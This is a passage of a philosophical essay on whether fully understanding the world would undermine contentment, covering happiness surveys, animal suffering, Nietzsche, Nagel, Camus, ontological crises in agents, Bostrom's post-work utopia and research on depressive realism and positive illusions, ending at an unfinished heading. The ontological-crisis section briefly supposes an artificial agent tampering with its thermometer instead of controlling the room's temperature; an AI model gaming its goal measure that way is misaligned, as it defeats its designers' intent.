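Marsh believes in such facts. He assumes that well-being has objective dimensions, so a person can be wrong about how well life is going, just as one can be wrong about one's cholesterol. But he finds some plausibility in David Velleman's remark that people's judgments of their own lives are partly self-fulfilling, because liking parts of one's life can help make them good. Someone who believes in such facts would also still have to show that a life is bad before attributing the wish to continue it to a bias.

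### What people report

People looking back on an episode give too much weight to its last and most intense moments, as *Measuring affect dynamics* explains. Psychologists can reduce this bias with experience sampling, in which they ask people repeatedly during the day how they feel at that moment. *Emotions in Everyday Life* (Trampe, Quoidbach and Taquet, 2015) used a smartphone app to follow more than 11,000 people, who felt positive emotions 2.5 times as often as negative ones. Joy was the most frequent emotion, followed by love and anxiety, and people fairly often felt positive and negative emotions at once.

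People who use such an app are not a random sample of humanity. The polling company Gallup comes closer to one, interviewing about 1,000 people in most countries it covers. Its questions are about the previous day, so the answers rely a little on memory. In Gallup's 2024 report, according to Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024), 73% of people had experienced a lot of enjoyment the day before and 73% had smiled or laughed a lot. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) covers negative feelings in 140 countries in 2025. It found that 38% of people had felt worry during a lot of the previous day, 36% stress, 33% physical pain, 26% sadness and 23% anger. All five figures are higher than in 2006, and pain has risen by ten points.

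These figures measure how often people have feelings, but not how strong the feelings are. If a man laughs at breakfast and breaks his hip at lunch, we could record one good feeling and one bad one, even though the pain was much stronger than the amusement.

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied how much extra weight people give to suffering. They asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy or extremely unhappy, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. When the happiness and suffering were mild, a ratio of about 1.5 was enough. The ratio of 2.5 in everyday emotions falls between these numbers, which is somewhat encouraging because most everyday feelings are probably mild.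 But the participants were weighing whole lives, and people may weigh moments differently.

Another method is to ask people whether they would rather miss an experience. critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) describes a study in which three psychologists asked 8,500 people, at random times, whether they would skip to the end of what they were doing if this had no bad consequences, so that someone making tea would suddenly find themselves drinking it. People chose to skip about 40% of their lives. According to the account that Fast Company Middle East quotes, their bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones, and for more than a tenth of people the bad outweighed the good. The sample leaned towards wealthier and better-educated people. The blog's title overstates the result, since someone might skip a dull bus ride merely because they are impatient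 to reach the beach.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill reports a survey in which 40% of Americans said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16% said the reverse, and 44% said the two were about even. Nine percent wished they had never been born. In Verasight's poll, far more than 40% agreed that their life is good. The surveys are separate, but if both are roughly right, many Americans call their lives good without thinking they contain more happiness than suffering. Perhaps they are counting their life goals, as Gloor would expect.

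### Where is zero?

The most widely used measure of how people judge their lives is a ladder. Gallup's interviewers ask people to place their current life between 0, the worst possible life for them, and 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for 2023–2025 ranging from 7.8 in Finland to 1.4 in Afghanistan. To tell from these scores whether people's lives are worth living, we would need to know where on the ladder a life stops being good for the person living it.

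Researchers have tried asking people, and the answers vary widely. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight estimates of the neutral point, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. The lowest came from asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point on the ladder life is worse than dying. The highest came from asking 101 people, probably in Britain, what level would be minimally acceptable for living an extra year. No country's average falls below 0.56 and only Afghanistan's falls below 2.82, but 82 of the 147 countries average below 6.05.

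The answer depends largely on how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, one group put the point at which life is no longer worth living at 1.26, while another put the balance between being satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. So people apparently think a life can be well worth living without being satisfactory, which makes contentment harder to reach than a life worth living. The samples were small (79 and 128 people). Dupret and Plant doubt that surveys alone can find the neutral point, because it depends on what well-being is. A hedonist might place it where happiness and unhappiness balance, while someone who equates well-being with life satisfaction might let each person choose.

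Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, argues that suffering predominates. He treats the middle of the ladder as neutral. The world average is a little above 5, which looks like a small surplus of happiness, but giving double weight to scores below the middle, in line with Caviola's results, makes the balance negative. He adds, fairly, that surveys tend to miss people who are homeless, displaced or very ill. The doubling is more doubtful, because people may already have given their suffering extra weight when they chose a rung. And if the neutral point is near 2 or 3, he has counted many worthwhile lives as suffering.

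Full information would also change the ladder. Someone who vividly grasped how good and how bad a human life can be might redefine its top and bottom rungs, so we can't predict from present answers where they would place themselves.

### Other animals

All of these surveys leave out animals, and an informed agent with our compassion would have to count them. Metzinger points out that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", and that even a superintelligence probably could not liberate them. Schopenhauer suggested that anyone who thinks pleasure outweighs pain should compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten.

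The prey in that comparison is at the worst moment of its life, and it may have had many peaceful mornings before then. But many animals die very young. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of a pair's offspring survive to breed. If very young fish can suffer, there may be an enormous number of short lives with little in them except a bad death. Gloor's point about life goals doesn't help much here, because a newly hatched cod has no goals that could make up for such a death.

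The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995, using a simple evolutionary model, that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019, he and Zach Groff found an error in the model, and the corrected version doesn't settle which is greater. Feelings presumably use energy, so if failure is very common, natural selection may make the suffering that goes with it less intense. We also don't know which animals feel anything. A fully informed agent would know, and because there are so many fish and insects, the answer could affect the total more than everything people have said about their own lives.

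### Living it again

Schopenhauer was confident that no sincere person of sound mind would, at the end of life, want to go through it again. ARK (2018) asked 16-year-olds in Northern Ireland whether they would have their lives the same way if they could live them over, and 43% agreed while 38% disagreed. But Schopenhauer's claim was about people at the end of life, and the teenagers who disagreed may only have wanted a better life rather than no life.

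Friedrich Nietzsche, who had admired Schopenhauer and then turned against him, made the same question into a test. In *The Gay Science* (1882), he imagines a demon who tells you that you will have to live your life again countless times, with every pain and every joy in the same order. You might curse the demon, or you might once have experienced a moment so tremendous that you would call the news divine. The test doesn't require a neutral point or a rule for weighing pains against pleasures. You also can't pass it by forgetting parts of your life, because you have to want all of it, including the parts you would rather not think about.

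In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche wrote that judgments about the value of life can never be true, and are of interest only as symptoms of the people who make them. The living are parties to the dispute, so they cannot judge it. He therefore did not think that passing the test proves life to be good. If he is right, neither Metzinger's adviser nor the optimists could show whether our wish to exist is an error.

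The test is much harder for someone who knows about everyone else. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche says that whoever has said yes to a single joy has said yes to all woe, because all things are entangled. A happy man who welcomes the return of his own life must then also welcome the return of a stranger's child burning to death. If he could do so without reluctance, we might suspect that he had stopped caring about the child. But contentment does not require this much, since a grieving widow may be content with the world and still refuse to have her husband die again.

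## Would full understanding take away meaning or interest?

Someone who understood everything could decide that the world contains more good than bad and still not feel at home in it. They might conclude that none of it matters, or that some of the things they loved do not exist, or they might have nothing left to find out. These worries do not depend on how much suffering there is.

When we learn something upsetting, the fact itself may trouble us, or only the experience of changing our minds. We can tell which by imagining someone who has known the fact from childhood. A boy who learns at fifteen that he is adopted may be upset for months, while his adopted sister, who has always known that she is, doesn't mind. His distress probably came from the change of belief and will probably pass. If his sister minded just as much, the fact itself would be the cause.

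### Stepping back

In *The Absurd* (1971), the philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected three common reasons for calling life absurd: that we are tiny, that we will soon be dead, and that nothing we do will matter in a million years. If nothing we do now will matter in a million years, he argued, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions will have stopped mattering. If a life of seventy years is absurd, an eternal one might be absurd forever, and it is hard to see how being larger would make life less absurd. Death also doesn't leave everything we do unjustified. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache, or stops a child from touching a hot stove, doesn't need a further purpose.

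Nagel thought a situation is absurd when our pretensions clash conspicuously with reality, as when someone makes a long speech for a motion that has already passed. The speaker can sit down, but we can't so easily stop taking our lives seriously and worrying about things like our careers and looks. We can also step back and watch ourselves as we might watch an ant struggling up a heap of sand. Our concerns then seem arbitrary, because we can defend them only by appealing to other things we happen to care about. Yet we go on taking them seriously. In Nagel's view, this makes our lives absurd, while a mouse's life isn't, because a mouse can't step back.

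Nagel thought no discovery about the world would remove life's absurdity. If we learned that other creatures were raising us for food, we would have a part in a larger plan, but that wouldn't give our lives meaning. Serving the glory of God is a more dignified purpose, but we can step back and question that too. So on Nagel's account, someone who had always known everything would still find life absurd. The absurdity would come from self-consciousness rather than from any particular fact, and nobody could be fully informed without self-consciousness.

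This conclusion may not hold if realists are right that there are objective facts about what matters. A fully informed agent could then examine its concerns and see that it had been right to have them. Nagel would say that it could still raise the doubt, but it would also be able to answer it. An agent that knew why a burned hand is bad would have no reason to feel foolish about guarding against burns. If there are no such facts, the agent will know that too, and Nagel's description fits it better.

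### Scorn or irony

The French writer Albert Camus, in *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), had explained the absurd differently. He thought it lay in the confrontation between our longing for clarity and a world that does not satisfy it, rather than in either one alone. For Camus, to understand is above all to unify. He wrote that if we could sum up everything in a single principle, we would feel "an intellectual joy" greater than anything in the myths about heaven, and that if we found that the universe could love and suffer as we do, we would be reconciled to it. Spinoza had hoped for something close to this, but Camus did not expect to attain it.

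Ignorance is part of the problem for Camus, and full understanding might solve it, depending on what there is to understand. He complained that scientists reduced the colored world to atoms and atoms to electrons, and then gave him only an image of a tiny planetary system. He also thought he could trace the whole surface of the world with his finger and know no more than before. An agent that knew every fact could no longer complain of ignorance, but it might still be disappointed to discover that no single principle unites the facts, or that one does and it has nothing to do with us.

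Camus responded with defiance. He refused both suicide and religious hope, and wanted to live with as much awareness as possible for as long as possible. *The Myth of Sisyphus* ends with Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock up a hill forever. Each time the rock rolls down, he walks after it and thinks about "the whole extent of his wretched condition". Camus held that scorn can overcome any fate, and that Sisyphus sometimes walks down in joy. Aronson, in *Life's absurdity is a cause for happiness*, takes this to mean that being aware of our condition makes us superior to it.

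Camus says we must imagine Sisyphus happy, though Sisyphus knows the worst about his future. If Camus is right, knowing the worst does not rule out happiness. But Camus gives little reason to think Sisyphus would be happy rather than miserable. Even a happy Sisyphus would not be content, because he scorns his fate, and scorning it means refusing to be satisfied with it.

Nagel found this defiance romantic and slightly self-pitying. He argued that if nothing matters when we look at ourselves from far enough away, then that doesn't matter either, and we can live with irony instead of heroism or despair. Bob Plant's *Absurdity, Incongruity and Laughter* (2009) develops Nagel's criticism and recommends humor. Sisyphus could scorn the gods who sentenced him, but irony seems more sensible than scorn for an agent that knows there are no gods to scorn.

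It is easier to be ironic about our own affairs than about other people's. A surgeon may smile at how much she cares about her parking space, but we would be alarmed if she smiled at her concern for the child on her operating table. A surgeon who was ironic in Nagel's sense would still take things seriously, so she would do her best for the child and grieve if the child died. Irony may reconcile her to caring so much despite her insignificance, but Kołakowski's worry about compassion remains.

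### When something we value isn't there

When we step back in Nagel's way, we question our concern for things without doubting that they exist. But a true description of the world might leave out some of those things. An *ontology* here is a model of what exists and how it behaves. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it has defined its goals in terms of one ontology and then adopts a better one, in which those goals may have no clear meaning.

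Losing a religious faith can be a crisis of this kind. A nun who has tried for thirty years to please God and then stops believing in him has not exactly failed, because nothing would count as succeeding any more. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy, thinks the change is fairly mild, since she can remove God from her ontology and keep the rest (herself, other people and ordinary matter). But the severity also depends on how much of what she valued was tied to God. If pleasing God always came first, she may never have had to decide how much anything else mattered.

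The belief in a lasting self is harder to give up, because nearly all our plans involve it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's existence consists only in a body, a brain and a series of connected mental events. If no deeper self will be there to spend the money, why should a young man save for his old age? Parfit thought the young man could defensibly conclude that he has no special reason to care about the old man, or that the links of memory and character between them give him a reason. So two people could know all the facts about personal identity and still disagree about whether they have reason to save for old age.

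Parfit was happier after he stopped believing in a deeper self. His life had seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, but now he felt closer to other people and less troubled by his own death. An ontological crisis can therefore leave someone more content.

### Translating a goal

De Blanc wanted a procedure for getting an artificial agent through such a crisis. Suppose its designers tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which it will have under any theory. But an agent with that goal might tamper with the thermometer instead of controlling the room's temperature.

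De Blanc assumes that the agent has a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state in its old model according to how desirable that state is. His method matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old model, and gives each match a probability. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that match it, weighted by those probabilities:

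U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r)

Here s is a state in the new model, r is a state in the old one, U₀ and U₁ are the old and new utilities, and φ(r | s) is the probability that s corresponds to r. The sum is over all old states.

To find the right φ, de Blanc adds a second translation, from the old model to the new one. He wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, works out what an action would do there, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. A program adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

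De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. The table shows the best translation, rounded, from ten runs of the program with random starting points. The last column applies the same translation to an agent that had wanted to stand on the second square from the left.

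| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The first agent still wants to stand at the right end, as expected. The second now finds the middle square half as good as its target, although it had no attitude to a middle square before. The old goal did not require this compromise, though it may be a sensible one.

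De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc and needs too much computation for large models. The method also has to match every new state with some old state, so it can never yield the result that what the agent valued doesn't exist. This limitation matters for the nun. A farmer, for example, might want only to please a rain god and think that it rains when the god is pleased. If she learned meteorology, the method would probably match rainy weather with the god's being pleased, and she would end up wanting rain, though she might protest that she never cared about rain for its own sake.

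### Do people have a better procedure?

Dai argues that people face the same problem and have no clear procedure for solving it. He imagines a robot that collects loose change around the house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal was about coins and its new model doesn't include coins. Our everyday model treats people as basic and attaches pain to them rather like a label. Physics has no such labels, but instead of crashing, we keep our old model and values and use physics only for particular purposes.

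Dai thinks this is rather clever, because we never have to decide exactly which patterns of particles are pain. He doubts it would still work if people had thousands of copies of themselves or merged into group minds. Evolution gave us a jumble of models and values. Dai suspects there might be no way to translate them that is principled enough to satisfy us, in which case some nihilism might be justified.

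It seems more likely that too many translations would be acceptable. Several definitions of pain might all apply to a man with a broken leg, while only some apply to an early fetus or a shrimp. A fully informed agent would know everything that happens in the shrimp and might still have to choose between the definitions. The choice would be uncomfortable and might make the agent's values partly arbitrary, but it would not make the man's pain matter any less.

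### Explaining and explaining away

John Keats complained in his poem *Lamia* (1820) that philosophy, by which he meant science, would unweave the rainbow and empty the mines of gnomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied in *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008) that science explained the rainbow, which still exists, but explained away the gnomes, which never existed. In *Joy in the Merely Real* (2008), he added that people who can enjoy only what is mysterious will be disappointed by everything, since nothing real is mysterious in itself.

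This removes much of the threat. Love and pain, like the rainbow, are real even though they aren't basic ingredients of the universe. Parents still love their children if evolution explains why they do, although some philosophers think that evolutionary explanations do undermine our moral beliefs. If God and the deeper self don't exist, they are like the gnomes. We can explain why people believed in them, but we can't give the nun back the God she was trying to please.

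The essay *The scourge of perverse-mindedness* extends Yudkowsky's point to people who accept the facts but feel gloomy about them. Anyone who calls sexual attraction "merely" biochemistry adds a value judgment to a fact. The essay compares people who find materialism meaningless to someone who looks at a Seurat painting and asks what all the little dots are for. It also claims that materialism disappoints us only because we contrast it with souls and spirits that don't exist, and that it wouldn't bother us if it had always been the standard view.

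Many disappointments, including disappointment that we consist of matter, probably come from a change of belief, and a fully informed agent could get over them. But a woman who never believed in an afterlife can still be sorry that her brother is gone for good. A former believer who expected to see a brother again may feel the loss more sharply, but both are sad about the same fact.

The essay is also too dismissive of people who are sad that the universe will end, arguing that they shouldn't be depressed about something so far away. Distance may explain why few of us worry about it, but a fully informed agent would grasp distant facts as vividly as near ones.

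### Nothing left to find out

Discovery is different, because someone who had known everything from childhood would never have discovered anything. If that is a loss, knowledge itself causes it. The German writer Gotthold Lessing wrote in 1778 that if God offered him all truth in one hand and, in the other, only the striving for truth, along with endless error, he would humbly choose the striving.

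Camus thought nothing could make up for twenty missing years of life, but the English philosopher Bernard Williams thought one could also live too long. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek that Leoš Janáček turned into an opera. An elixir has kept her at age 42 for 300 years. Everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened, and she has become cold and bored. In the end she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

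Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. I may want a good dinner assuming I will be alive to eat it, but this doesn't give me a reason to stay alive. Other desires, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child, do give me such a reason, and Williams called these *categorical*. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), finds two requirements in Williams's argument about immortality. For me to have reason to go on living into the distant future, the person living then must be me, and that life must appeal to me now. Williams thought that no one could meet both requirements forever. If I keep the same categorical desires, I will eventually satisfy or lose interest in them, and if I acquire completely new ones, the person who has them won't be me.

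Many philosophers think Williams overstated his case. A. G. Gorman argues that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but that none of us has good reason to bet on being one of them. In *When Death Comes Too Late* (2021), Hauskeller defends Williams even though it is uncertain whether we would run out of things to live for.

Elina took 300 years to become so familiar with life, while a fully informed agent would be familiar with everything from the start. That wouldn't necessarily bore the agent, because people replay songs even when they know every note. They do get bored with tic-tac-toe once they know how to force a draw, because the fun was in not knowing who would win. So full information would spoil some pleasures and leave others alone, and how much the agent would lose depends on how much of what we care about requires not knowing what will happen.

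### Wanting and valuing

Mitchell-Yellin thinks that much of it is. He proposes replacing Williams's desires with values. To value something, in his sense, is to be disposed to think it good, to respond emotionally to how it is doing, to see reasons for responding this way, and to want to protect or promote it. It makes sense to stop wanting a watch once you have it, but it also makes sense to go on valuing it, and you may value it more once it is yours to look after. A woman who married at eighteen can still value her husband as she holds his hand in a hospice more than sixty years later.

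The same distinction applies to knowledge. Mitchell-Yellin notes that people can value pursuing something, and that this stops making sense once the pursuit is over. A biologist who values the search for how cells work would lose something if she suddenly knew all of biology. If she also values the cells, or understanding them, she would have more of what she cares about in that respect. Most scientists presumably value both the search and what it's about, so they would lose something, but they would not have to end up like Elina.

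One of Mitchell-Yellin's examples is more troubling for a fully informed agent than he intends. If a trustworthy oracle tells you that your watch will be safe forever, you have no reason to stay around to protect it, or even to check on it. He treats this as an exception, but a fully informed agent would know the future of everything it valued and would never need to check on anything. It would still have work to do when it could help something in danger. In a world without danger, it would have to value things in ways that don't involve looking after them, as people do when they enjoy a friend's company.

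Mitchell-Yellin worries more about losing what we value. Over an endless life, mortal friends will die, and landscapes and works of art will disappear. He argues that it makes no sense to go on valuing a watch after someone has melted it down, though we can still treasure our memories of it. So he thinks an immortal person's interest in life depends at least as much on what happens to the world as on that person's psychology. A fully informed agent would know about these losses in advance, which might be sad but would not be boring.

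### A world with nothing left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future he calls *post-instrumentality*, in which safe superintelligent machines can do everything better than we can, so nobody needs our efforts. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people in this world need not feel bored, since technology could give them any mixture of bliss and fascination they liked. But some would consider this cheating, because they want their lives to be interesting, not just to feel interesting. Abolishing boredom with a drug would also replace part of our values rather than develop them.

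Bostrom is unsure whether we would eventually run out of interesting art or scientific truths to contemplate. He suggests that we could gradually change what we find interesting and notice finer differences. Much of what we enjoy is also renewable, he argues. A person may exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades, but a cup of tea on their two-hundredth birthday may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Even a life with no growth left in it might be like "a living kaleidoscope", whose patterns keep changing although the rules are fixed. If an interesting life is one in which we learn quickly, we are already past the most interesting part, and Bostrom concedes that a toy xylophone probably interested his students more when they were one than his lectures will.

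For those who want some risk of failure, Bostrom suggests sports and games, much as mountaineers today climb peaks they could reach by helicopter. People could also observe religious rituals or carry out a dead grandmother's wishes, which no machine could do for them. A reviewer quoted in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, complains that Bostrom's book surveys possible answers instead of predicting what would happen. That description is fair, but a survey may be the most we can expect, since nobody has lived in such a world.

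The *Book Review* doubts that sports would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you could lift in two years, weightlifting would hardly be a contest. If everyone knew which religion was true and what each act of worship achieved, going to church might feel like filing taxes. These objections apply to faith and suspense, which require some ignorance, but not to pleasures like drinking tea. A believer who wanted to be close to God, rather than to have faith in him, might be delighted to know which religion was true and what worship achieved.

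Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the rules of utopia would not apply and a climber who fell would really die. The review raises the question of whether people might also go there to have their knowledge erased, so that they could believe blindly again or lift weights without knowing their limits. They might well be content there, but their contentment would depend on ignorance, as the young Siddhartha's did in his palace.

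## Does seeing things accurately make people less happy?

If contentment generally depended on ignorance, we would expect people who see things accurately to be less happy than people who don't. Psychologists have looked for this pattern since the 1970s. They have asked whether depressed people judge more accurately than others, whether people who flatter themselves are happier, and what happens to people who have just learned something bad about their future.

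### The green light

In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published four experiments in which students estimated how much control they had over a green light. In each round, a student could press a button or leave it alone. The student's real control was the difference between how often the light came on after a press and how often it came on without one. If the light came on 75% of the time in both cases, the student had no control, even though pressing seemed to work most of the time.

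Alloy and Abramson were testing a theory that depression involves learned helplessness, which predicted that depressed students would underestimate their control. But the depressed students were accurate in all four experiments. The other students overestimated their control when they had none but the light came on often or they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when they had some but didn't want the outcome. Alloy and Abramson called the depressed students "sadder but wiser", and their hypothesis is now called *depressive realism*.

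Other psychologists ran dozens of similar studies, with mixed results. In *Depressive realism* (2012), Moore and Fresco pooled 75 of them, with 7,305 participants, and found that depressed people were more realistic by only 0.07 standard deviations. Both groups were too optimistic on average, by 0.14 standard deviations for the depressed and 0.29 for the others.

Yeung, Lam and Chan (2026) found the opposite in a much larger analysis, *Depression and accuracy of judgment*, which combined 151 samples totaling 33,043 people. Depression was associated with slightly less accurate judgment, by 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen depressed person would be less accurate than a randomly chosen non-depressed person about 52 or 53 times in 100. Both this average and the earlier one are close to zero.

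The results behind these averages varied with the task and the severity of depression. Yeung and colleagues found realism more often when people judged their own control, or when a task was about themselves or needed complex analysis. Distortion was more likely in severely depressed patients and in people judging ambiguous social situations. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study shows that a depressive mood may encourage sound judgment* gives examples of both realism and distortion. People in a depressed mood were better at telling which speakers in a set of video clips were lying, but those with severe symptoms were worse at recognizing what other people felt.

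Studies that didn't mention depressive realism were also more likely to find distortion. Perhaps psychologists who believed in the hypothesis tended to find what they expected, though they may also have chosen different tasks.

### A failed replication

In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated a version of the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, after publicly registering their plan. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes the design. Each person played 40 rounds in one of three conditions. In two, pressing the button had no effect on the light, which came on a quarter of the time in one condition and three-quarters of the time in the other. In the third, the person had some control. To measure overconfidence, the psychologists also asked participants to guess their scores on an intelligence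 test.

Depressive symptoms were not associated with greater realism on either task. Among the online workers, the more depressed people overestimated their control, perhaps because they were also more anxious. Among the students, depression made little difference.

In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, Alloy objected that the new study had repeated only the second of the original four experiments, which had the least robust findings. She added that the study had measured depression before the day of the test, so people's moods could have changed, and had asked them about the light repeatedly instead of once at the end. She also noted that the non-depressed participants had shown no illusion of control, which made the result hard to interpret.

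That last objection is a good one, because depressed people can't be freer of an illusion that nobody has. It also suggests that the illusion is more fragile than the popular version of depressive realism requires. Alloy herself rejects that version, and says it "simply isn't true" that depressed people see the world more accurately.

The original effect sometimes reappears. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.90 on average, while mildly depressed people rated theirs at 1.16. The correct answer was zero. If the groups didn't really differ, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 21, so this is weak evidence by itself.

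### Right for the wrong reasons

*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* argues that when depressed people give the more accurate answer, it may be because they press the button less, not because they see more clearly. Suppose the light comes on in three-quarters of the rounds whatever anyone does. Someone who presses in 36 of 40 rounds will see the light come on 27 times after a press and only 3 times without one, and may easily think that pressing works. Someone who presses in 20 rounds will see it come on 15 times with a press and 15 times without. If the argument is right, depressed people have collected better evidence by accident, and a cheerful person who pressed less often would do as well.

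The pauses between rounds may matter too. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, Msetfi and colleagues found the original effect only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. During a pause, nobody presses the button and the light stays off. Suppose a student presses in 20 rounds and doesn't press in another 20, and the light comes on 15 times in each case, so the student has no control. If we count 20 pauses as more rounds without a press, the light came on in 75% of the rounds with a press but only 15 of the 40 without one, or 37.5%. Someone who reasoned this way would be right to report some control, and the depressed students would have ignored part of the evidence.

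*Depressive realism and clinical depression* reports that patients diagnosed with major depression were consistently more negative than other people. When they seemed more accurate, it was largely because they had applied the wrong rule of thumb to less accurate information. For example, a person who always reports having little control will be right when they have none.

The evidence doesn't support treating depressed people as better informed, which weakens one argument a pessimist might make. Benatar claimed that most of us rate our lives too highly, and depressive realism seemed to identify people who had lost that illusion and were miserable. The evidence also doesn't show that depressed people are wrong about the value of life, because a task with a button and a light doesn't test that.

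### Are illusions good for us?

In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued more broadly that mentally healthy people typically think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events, and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. In their view, these *positive illusions* help people be happy, care about others, and work productively. This directly challenged the view, held by many clinicians, that mental health requires seeing reality accurately.

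In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) tested the claim on 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. They defined self-enhancement as a tendency to hold unrealistically positive views of oneself. In studies where people reported their own happiness, life satisfaction or depression, those who self-enhanced more tended to be better off. The correlation was a modest 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation between people.

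When people rate both their own intelligence and their own happiness, someone who exaggerates one may exaggerate the other as well, and the blog Replication Index argues that this alone would produce a positive correlation. Dufner and colleagues had anticipated the problem and separately analysed studies in which friends, relatives or clinicians judged how well adjusted a person was. The correlation fell to 0.12 but didn't disappear. In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement also predicted later adjustment, with a coefficient of 0.14 after allowing for how well adjusted people were at the start. Strangers tended to like self-enhancers, but people who already knew them liked them no more than they liked others.

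### Flattering or inflated?

Most of these studies used measures that can't separate illusion from justified confidence. Someone may rate their own intelligence very highly because they overestimate it, or because they are very intelligent. In 25 of the studies, psychologists had an outside standard, such as a test score or a friend's rating, and the correlation was still 0.20. Dufner and colleagues concluded that inflated self-ratings, rather than real ability, were responsible for the correlation, but this doesn't quite follow.

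Suppose Ana rates her intelligence at 120 but scores 100, Ben rates his at 120 and scores 120, and Cara rates hers at 100 and scores 100. If having a high opinion of oneself makes people happy, Ana and Ben should be equally happy, and happier than Cara. If overestimating oneself makes people happy, Ana should be happier than both of the others. A study that compares only Ana and Cara can't distinguish between these explanations, because Ana both has a higher opinion of herself and overestimates herself.

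Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Enhanced versus simply positive*, proposed a way to separate the two. It starts from an ordinary regression, which predicts happiness from self-view and ability together:

H = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T + e

Here H is happiness, S is the person's rating of their own ability, T is their test score, and e is what the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient β₁ gives the effect of self-view among people of equal ability, and β₂ gives the effect of ability among people with equal self-views. In *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement* (2018), the same team explain that an inflated self-view makes people happier only if β₁ is positive *and* β₂ is negative. Older methods missed the second condition, which requires that, of two people who think equally well of themselves, the less able one is happier.

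Older methods usually subtracted ability from self-view, or statistically removed it, and then correlated the remainder with happiness. This can mislead. Suppose self-ratings correlate 0.3 with test scores and 0.2 with happiness, and test scores make no further difference to happiness. Then being mistaken makes nobody happier, and Ana and Ben are equally happy. Yet if we statistically remove test scores from the self-ratings, what remains correlates about 0.19 with happiness, almost exactly the 0.20 found in the meta-analysis. The real data may not have this structure, but we can't tell from the correlation alone whether they do.

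Humberg and colleagues reanalyzed three studies of intelligence with 566 participants and found that many apparent benefits of self-enhancement were benefits of a positive self-view alone. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) later used five studies with 2,823 people, in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, to compare six hypotheses about how people's views of their own reasoning ability and vocabulary relate to adjustment. A positive self-view best predicted most measures of adjustment. They found a few specific effects of inflation, and little support for the idea that accuracy is good for people or that a slight overestimate is ideal.

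So Ben can see himself accurately and be as happy as Ana. But if Ana learned the truth, her self-rating would fall from 120 to 100, and if self-view really affects happiness, she would become less happy, like Cara. Someone who had underrated themselves would become happier. Since most people seem to overrate themselves, learning the truth about ourselves might make us a little less happy on average, even though being wrong doesn't in itself make anyone happier. With a coefficient of 0.2, lowering someone's self-view by one standard deviation would lower their happiness by 0.2 standard deviations.

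Thielmann, Back and Bleidorn (2026) questioned 17 experts in several rounds for *A consensus statement on self-knowledge*. The experts likewise agreed that the benefits of self-knowledge depend on the context. According to the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), they thought people could find it distressing to realize they are impulsive or unreliable, but that knowing one's relative strengths usually helps when choosing a job.

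### Learning bad news

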